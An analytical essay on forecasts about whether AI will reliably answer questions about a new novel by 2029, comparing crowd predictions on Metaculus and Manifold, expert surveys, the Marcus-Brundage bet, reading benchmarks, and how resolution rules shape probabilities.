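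Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, concludes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on the tests and much too low on revenue. For the end of 2026, she forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 had already reached 174, according to The Epoch Brief of 11 November 2026. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the extra 5 points equal about four months of progress. The score also came more than a month and a half before the end of the year, so progress was about six months ahead of her forecast.

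### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they acknowledged that experts on politics had predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation, but hoped that steady long-run trends would make AI easier to predict.

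After ChatGPT came out, the essayist Scott Alexander compared researchers' forecasts of AI milestones with what had happened, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median researcher expected and six later, and the misses were mostly small. The researchers had correctly predicted that a machine would be able to write a high school history essay in 2023.

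Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly different researchers, and their forecasts were poor. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of the nine three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would reach a poker milestone in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that a program had reached it in 2019.

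Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds sensible, such as five, instead of a date. His evidence is that the typical predicted date moved three years later between surveys held six years apart, half the shift expected if everyone had picked the same number of years again. If he is right, the 2016 group may have done well largely because five to ten years happened to be right at the time.

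The milestone nearest to Marcus's task is giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer. The 2016 group expected AI to reach it in 2026 and the 2022 group in 2032, but Alexander says AI reached it in 2022. The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2016 group expected that in 2066 machines would prove theorems worthy of top journals, and the 2022 group expected this in 2037, but The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an open problem since 1946.

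The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016, Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, it was 2138. Respondents who had thought hard about the subject would not give answers 77 years apart to such similar questions.

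Alexander says that deciding whether a milestone has been reached is also subjective. His table for the first survey lists human-level speech transcription as achieved in 2022, but his table for the second lists it as not yet achieved. The tables conflict in the same way on building a 3D model from a video. Without those two milestones, the 2016 group would have four early milestones instead of six.

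### Sceptics and optimists

Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, published in December 2025, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. They included predictions that artificial general intelligence would not arrive, that AI agents would be unreliable and that models would continue to hallucinate, or confidently make false statements.

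He judged his own predictions, and many were easy to get right. Nine of the 17 were that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or limited profits. Predicting no change is hard to beat over a single year, as the superforecasters found, but it works much less well over the seven and a half years of his prediction about novels, because small changes add up. His count also leaves out his less confident predictions. One was that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but by the end of that year he was writing that they might rise before they fell.

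In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus concedes that he was "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large funding round. He also thinks he overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024.

Marcus made one high-confidence prediction that bears directly on novels. He expected no system to solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marks this as correct but adds that AI could "perhaps" already pass the reading task. Marcus thought AI might not have solved any of the ten. They agreed about the prediction but differed on whether AI could do the reading task, which is the one the crowds are forecasting.

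The roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions in January 2018 about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and has graded them every year since. In his eighth review, he finds that they held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers thought him very pessimistic in 2018. Much of his list concerns machines that must work in the physical world, where progress has been slower than on written tests.

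The optimists have done worse over short periods. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor evaluates, nine were too optimistic. Elon Musk thought that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it to be writing 90% of code within six months. Taylor chose the predictions informally and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect the most progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, estimated in February 2026 that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an advance that was forecast to take three years would take a little over four and a half.

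Sceptics did well when they predicted that AI would remain unreliable for another year, while optimists did badly when they predicted sweeping changes by early dates. Both records provide little evidence about a narrow written task with a deadline several years away. Forecasts of test scores are more comparable, and they have more often been too low than too high.

### What 99% can mean

A forecast about novels combines a guess about AI with a guess about the person who settles the question. If *c* is the chance that AI will have the ability in time, *s* the chance of a "yes" if it does, and *w* the chance of a "yes" if it doesn't, then

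P(yes) = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*w*

On QuALITY, the crowd was roughly right about the ability, but the record did not show it. If forecasters are 98% sure of the ability but see a 5% chance that nobody runs a proper test or that the judge is too strict, they should forecast about 93%. A lenient judge has the opposite effect. Suppose the judge would probably accept any system with a high average score, so that the chance of accepting one that isn't truly reliable (*w*) is 90%. A forecaster could then reasonably say 99% while giving only a 90% chance that AI will be truly reliable.

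The past record can't confirm a probability as high as 99%. Prieto cites an analysis by Metaculus of every AI question it had settled by early 2023, of which 64 had yes-or-no answers. Even if the crowd had been 99% sure on all 64 and right every time, the rule of three would rule out only error rates above about 5%. The crowd was surely less confident about most of them, and the questions were not independent, since one breakthrough can settle several at once. Metaculus has settled more questions since, but confirming 99% would take about 300 independent ones, all forecast with 99% confidence and all correct.

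Crowd forecasts of 96% and 99% therefore deserve about the same trust, and the crowd's record alone supports a probability of no more than about 95% in either case. A higher probability needs separate evidence about how well models read and how the judge will decide. The probability that AI will be reliable should be lower still, because a question can resolve as "yes" on a standard easier than reliability.

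## What forecasters and experts expect by 2030

The crowds on two forecasting sites are almost sure that Marcus's prediction about novels will be wrong. Marcus, some literary critics and several designers of reading tests are more sceptical of AI. The two groups disagree partly about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2029 and partly about how good its answers have to be.

### The forecast on Metaculus

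Within two weeks of Marcus's letter, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett posted the prediction on Metaculus as *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, with a deadline of the start of 2030. He also posted Marcus's other four tasks. In *Mantic Monday* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten roundup of forecasts published more than five months before ChatGPT's release, Scott Alexander noted that the crowd already thought Musk would probably win the bet if he took it. Alexander thought that language models could already discuss famous books such as *Les Misérables*, and took Marcus to mean a new novel that nobody had discussed.

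By October 2024 the Metaculus forecast was 99%, from 397 people. It was still 99% in December, from 402 people, with the middle half of forecasts between 99% and 99.9%. By late 2025 it had reached 99.8%, from 415 people, according to the related questions listed on Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016).

The rise from 99% to 99.8% cuts the implied chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. Metaculus scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Someone who moves from 99% to 99.8% gains ln(0.998/0.99), or about 0.008, if the answer is yes, and loses ln(0.01/0.002), or about 1.6, if it is no. The move raises the expected score only if the chance of a "no" is below about 0.5%. The crowd's record on AI questions is far too short to justify that much confidence.

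The crowd gives Marcus's other tasks quite different chances, so the 99.8% reflects more than general enthusiasm about AI. In December 2024 it gave 99% to following a film and 90% to converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In July 2025, the 302 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* gave it only 26%. A question on whether AI will manage more than two of the five tasks stood at 96%, which fits the separate forecasts because a system that can handle films and novels needs only one more.

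Metaculus could also settle the novel question as "ambiguous", as it did with the Winograd question, whose page shows the 99.8% as a related forecast. That question, posted in 2016, was whether AI would make significant progress in a 2018 contest that tests whether programs can work out what a pronoun refers to. The crowd gave this a 33% chance. An ambiguous result neither rewards nor penalizes forecasters, so they can ignore the possibility. The 99.8% is therefore the chance of a "yes" if Metaculus reaches a verdict. If there is a 5% chance that it can't decide what "reliably" means, the chance of an official "yes" is 0.95 × 0.998, or about 95%.

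The question was still open in late 2025, which is also a little odd, because people who are 99.8% sure four years before a deadline presumably think AI can already do the task or very nearly can. Perhaps nobody had run a test convincing enough to settle the question.

### Manifold's version

By April 2025, 116 traders in the Manifold market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* had put the chance at 96%, trading mostly with play money. Marcus's phrase "In 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year, and vluzko, the market's creator and sole judge, chose the end.

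Manifold's traders may have been just as confident as Metaculus's forecasters, despite the lower figure. A trader who was certain of a "yes" could pay 96 for a share worth 100 at the end of 2029, a gain of about 4% over more than four and a half years, or less than 1% a year. Few people will tie up even play money for so little, so prices tend to stop short of 100%.

One early sceptic on the market posted a very short story that ChatGPT had failed to understand. A man hears the patients of a mental hospital chanting "10, 10, 10" behind a fence. He looks through a hole, a stick pokes him in the eye, and as he leaves he hears "11, 11, 11". ChatGPT's answer was that the numbers seemed arbitrary. The sceptic expected progress to level off and thought longer stories would be exponentially harder. Around February 2025, another user posted DeepSeek R1's answer, which explained that the patients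 were counting the people they had poked. The joke is old, so an explanation of it may have been in R1's training data, but it may also have been in the earlier model's.

Manifold's traders are less sure that AI will stop making mistakes. In March 2026, they gave a 67% chance that pure language models will still hallucinate in 2029 and a 50% chance that these models will still make stupid errors. Both forecasts come from *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a market on a newer list of his predictions. They are compatible with 96% on novels if the traders expect errors to be rare, or expect systems to combine a language model with searching and checking. But if "reliably" means that a system almost never invents anything, the forecasts are hard to reconcile.

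### Short stories and summaries

Two other Metaculus questions concern related abilities, though few people have answered either.

The first is elifland's question about the best score on the hard part of QuALITY by January 2030. In February 2025 the median forecast was 97, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 93.1 to 98.9. A score of 97 means about 97.8% of answers are right. A system with that accuracy would have about a one-in-three chance of answering 50 questions in a row correctly, and QuALITY's texts are only a twentieth of the length of a novel. However, some of the answers marked wrong would be due to mistakes in the answer key.

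The second is Metaculus' *When will an AI model capable of autonomously generating accurate and complete* (2024), on when accurate and complete book summaries, generated autonomously by AI, will be commonly available. In December 2024, the median forecast from 21 people was August 2025. The median later moved to 30 May 2026, with 22 forecasters. Both dates have passed, and the question was still open in June 2026.

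A missed median is only mild evidence of slow progress, because the forecasters gave a later date a 50% chance. "Complete" may also be a demanding standard. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, readers checked summaries and found that even the best model left out important events. Someone would have to read the books to show that this is no longer true.

Together, these forecasts give a 25% chance that success comes after December 2027 and a 2.5% chance that it comes after the start of 2035, so the chance of success before 2030 is between 75% and 97.5%. These forecasters thus seem less sure of accurate summaries than the Metaculus crowd is of reliable answers. This may be because they are a different and much smaller group, but a strict standard for summaries would also explain the gap.

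| Question | Date of figure | People | Forecast | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers about a novel before 2030 (Metaculus) | Late 2025 | 415 | 99.8% | The site's administrators |
| The same task by the end of 2029 (Manifold) | April 2025 | 116 | 96% | The creator, with a new novel |
| Best score on QuALITY's hard part by January 2030 (elifland) | February 2025 | 11 | 97 | The best recorded score |
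| Accurate and complete book summaries (Metaculus) | After December 2024 | 22 | 30 May 2026 | The site's administrators |

### The challenge to Musk and the bet with Brundage

Marcus's original challenge to Musk set five tasks, including one about novels, and AI would have to manage at least three for Musk to win. Marcus offered $100,000, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other supporters soon raised the total to $500,000. According to Wadhwa and Marcus, the writer Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Now Foundation's website, next to a related one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. No reply from Musk is on record, so there is no bet to settle.

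On 31 August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on this and on a similar prediction from 2024, and got no answer either time. Marcus still thinks machines struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, and his first example is not making things up. Invented details would make answers about a novel unreliable, so Marcus evidently still stands by the reliability part of his own prediction.

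His bet with Miles Brundage does have an opponent and a date. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, one of which is answering questions about new novels. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Taken literally, these terms are fair only to someone who thinks Brundage has a chance of at least

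20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 91%

Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. They also warn that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and can't be used to infer Marcus's.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, while the site's question about novels stood at 99%. Both forecasts can be right because Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks, and the list includes Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. If AI failed at those three, he would lose even if it read novels well.

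Forecasters were less certain that progress on the easier tasks would be slow. In September 2025, Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* listed a market that gave a 28% chance of AI solving more than four of the ten tasks before the end of that year.

The rules of the bet are generous to AI in two ways. The judges decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, so a task can count even if no company has demonstrated it. This avoids the problem with QuALITY, where nobody updated the leaderboard. The suggested limit per task is also high, at about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, which is enough to ask each question many times and take the most common answer.

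The bet's judges could give the first formal verdict on the novel task, two years before the forecast questions close. But they may never need to rule on it, because Marcus wins once they agree that AI has failed at any three tasks.

### Why Marcus and Davis expect failure

The argument that Marcus and Davis make against current AI has roughly four steps:

1. To explain why a character does something, a reader needs knowledge of people and objects that the text does not supply.
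2. Language models learn patterns in text, which imitate such knowledge without amounting to it.
3. The imitation breaks down in unfamiliar cases, and more data will not prevent this.
4. A new novel contains many unfamiliar cases, so a model's answers about it will be unreliable.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus defended the second in February 2026, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that people who think general intelligence has arrived are confusing good statistical approximation with intelligence. In their view, high scores on particular tasks are not enough to show general intelligence, which also requires reliability and an ability to cope with new situations.

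This argument gives little reason to bet against AI on novels, though it may well be right about general intelligence. Answering questions about a novel is a particular task, and if a system can do well on such tasks without general intelligence, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold, it might do well on this one. Marcus needs the stronger claim that imitation will produce too many wrong answers about new books.

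That claim depends on the third step. In *Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren*, an interview with a German newspaper also from February 2026, Stephan describes Marcus as holding that language models have technical limits that no amount of data will overcome, and that they will never be completely reliable. The best reply is that the task does not require complete reliability. Careful readers make mistakes too, so a model could match them without ever being perfect. OpenAI's o1 was already close to flawless on short passages by January 2025, which would be unlikely if language models had a high minimum error rate. The 2022 prediction is also about AI in general, so a system that checks a language model's answers against the book would count.

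Marcus has a reasonable answer to this. Short passages contain few surprises, but a novel can invent the rules of an entire world, and the 2024 models tested on NoCha did worst on novels that do this. A model could also match people's error rate and still make a few mistakes that no reader would make, such as answering that Tom Arden drowned Pask in *The Lock-Keeper*. It is an open question how often the best current models make such mistakes in books they have never seen.

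### What critics and test designers doubt

In June 2022 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten who had trained as a literary critic suggested that people underestimate how hard it is to establish what happens in a story. The commenter mocked people on Twitter who thought the film and novel tasks were somewhere between easy and certain for AI. In *Jaws*, for example, viewers never see one of the shark's victims die, and have to infer the death from a wrecked boat and a body. Someone who had watched the film only once could get even a question about plain events wrong, such as how many people the shark kills.

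The critic wanted a small panel of people to try the questions first, but this step also weakens the case against AI. If ordinary viewers miss a death in *Jaws*, a fair test must either drop the question or not penalize an AI for missing it too. The people on Twitter were also closer to right than one would have guessed from the models of June 2022.

The teacher who questioned ChatGPT about Roberto Bolaño's novel doubts that ChatGPT reads at all. According to the teacher's blog post, *The Savage Detectives VI*, ChatGPT takes its interpretations from what other people have written, and was so vague about its sources that the teacher worried about unknowingly plagiarizing another scholar. This objection is much weaker when a model has the full text of a novel published last month, because almost no criticism of the novel exists yet.

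People who build reading tests worry more about shortcuts. Moskvichev, a researcher quoted in Nautilus, and a colleague had GPT-3.5 summarize short sections of books to build a training set called NarrativeXL. Models trained on it improved but still made mistakes about half the time, which Moskvichev blames on their tendency to find the quickest path to an answer. Those models are several generations old, but shortcuts are still a problem in tests that use true-or-false or multiple-choice questions.

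Yu, Karpinska and their colleagues have doubts about how well AI systems answer questions that depend on an entire book. Models from 2024 and 2025 did badly on such questions. Nobody has published comparable scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are far more capable, so these models may do better, but nobody has shown that the problem is gone.

This literature is also biased toward tasks that models fail. Some designers of long-text tests require a large gap between human and machine performance, because a test without one is of little use to researchers. Repeated findings that models do badly on novels are therefore partly a result of how researchers choose tasks, and a poor guide to how often models fail on the questions an ordinary reader would ask.

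### The case from the pace of progress

Optimists mostly argue from trends. They say that AI systems have improved quickly on almost every written test, that reading improves along with everything else, and that three more years are enough for these systems to answer questions about full-length novels reliably.

Barnett's change of mind supports them. He wrote the Metaculus question in 2022, when he expected slow progress. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes how he and a colleague offered to bet people who expected rapid progress, at even odds, that no more than one of several events would happen before 2026. Two of the events were a score above 80% on every MMLU exam subject and a score above 90% on the MATH problems. A later comment on the market, apparently by Barnett, includes the admission that "my AI timelines were simply too long".

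Some people inside the companies expect much more. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying in 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on whether AI had reached general intelligence. He expected it within a couple of years. He thought AI would still be uneven, but that even its weakest performance would be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. If he is right, reading a novel would be easy for AI. But Brockman has an obvious interest in the claim, and Marcus disputes the part about AI's weakest performance.

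Marcus replies in the same article that he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem. He points out that the "scaling laws" behind the optimism are observed regularities, like the old trend in computer chips, and argues that they have begun to fade. He is right that a trend can stop, but this one has not so far. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the recent trend on Epoch AI's index in November 2026.

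If progress on NoCha slowed to half its recent pace, the rough extrapolation suggests that models would match its human readers between about the middle of 2028 and the middle of 2030 or a little later, instead of in 2027 or 2028. The deadline would then fall inside the range, and a forecast of 99% would be much too high even for matching people on average. Fable 5.2's score makes a slowdown of that size look less likely, but the chance of one is still more than one in 500.

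The weakest step in the optimists' case is from high scores to reliable answers. On SQuAD 2.0 the two came years apart, yet most arguments from trends rest on the assumption that high scores automatically bring reliability.

### No survey has asked this question

No one appears to have surveyed AI researchers or an expert panel about when AI will read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. The large surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues covered related abilities. In the 2016 survey, Alexander reports, researchers expected AI to answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2026 and to write a New York Times best-seller in 2046. Reading a novel would presumably come between the two, but those dates are 20 years apart. By Alexander's count, AI reached the first milestone in 2022.

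So there is no expert consensus to compare with the crowd forecasts. Marcus, Brockman and the others have strong views and often speak in public, and they are hardly a representative sample of their professions. Researchers who test models on novels mostly report what existing models got wrong, and seldom estimate how likely models are to succeed by 2030.

A survey would have to define the task carefully to be useful. Commenters on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* argued over whether AI could transcribe speech as well as a typical human. OpenAI had compared its system, Whisper, with professional transcribers, not typical humans. Understanding a novel is much harder to define than transcribing speech.

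### How 99% and serious doubt can both be reasonable

A forecaster and a researcher may agree about what AI will be able to do in 2029 and still give very different probabilities, because the forecaster is estimating whether a question will resolve as "yes", while the researcher may be estimating whether a reader could trust the system's answers about any new novel.

Questions that ask whether *any* AI will pass *before* a certain date favor a "yes". A success at any time settles them, while a failure only means that someone can try again. Suppose a judge asks 20 questions about a new novel and passes a system that makes at most one mistake. If errors are independent, the chances are as follows:

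| Accuracy per question | Passes a single test | Passes at least one of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 39% | 86% |
| 95% | 74% | 99.5% |
| 98% | 94% | Almost 100% |

Most people would not call a system reliable if it gets one answer in 20 wrong. But if the judge tried four times with different novels, or tried four systems of about the same quality, at least one pass would be almost certain. These figures are approximate because real errors cluster in difficult books. Neither Metaculus nor vluzko has announced such a test, but any informal trial on one or two books would have the same weakness.

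Showing that a system's error rate is below 1% would take hundreds of questions about dozens of novels, with only one attempt at each question. A system that is right 95% of the time would have almost no chance of passing such a test. A forecaster who expects the best systems of 2029 to be right about 95% to 98% of the time should therefore put the probability that one passes close to 99% for a lenient test and close to zero for this strict one.

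Forecasters may also differ in whether they study a question's written rules or respond to its title and their general impression of AI. A person who has recently had a good conversation with Claude about a novel may see no need to read the rules. The resulting probability is a reasonable guess about whether AI will impress a judge, but readers can't infer from it how many answers will be wrong.
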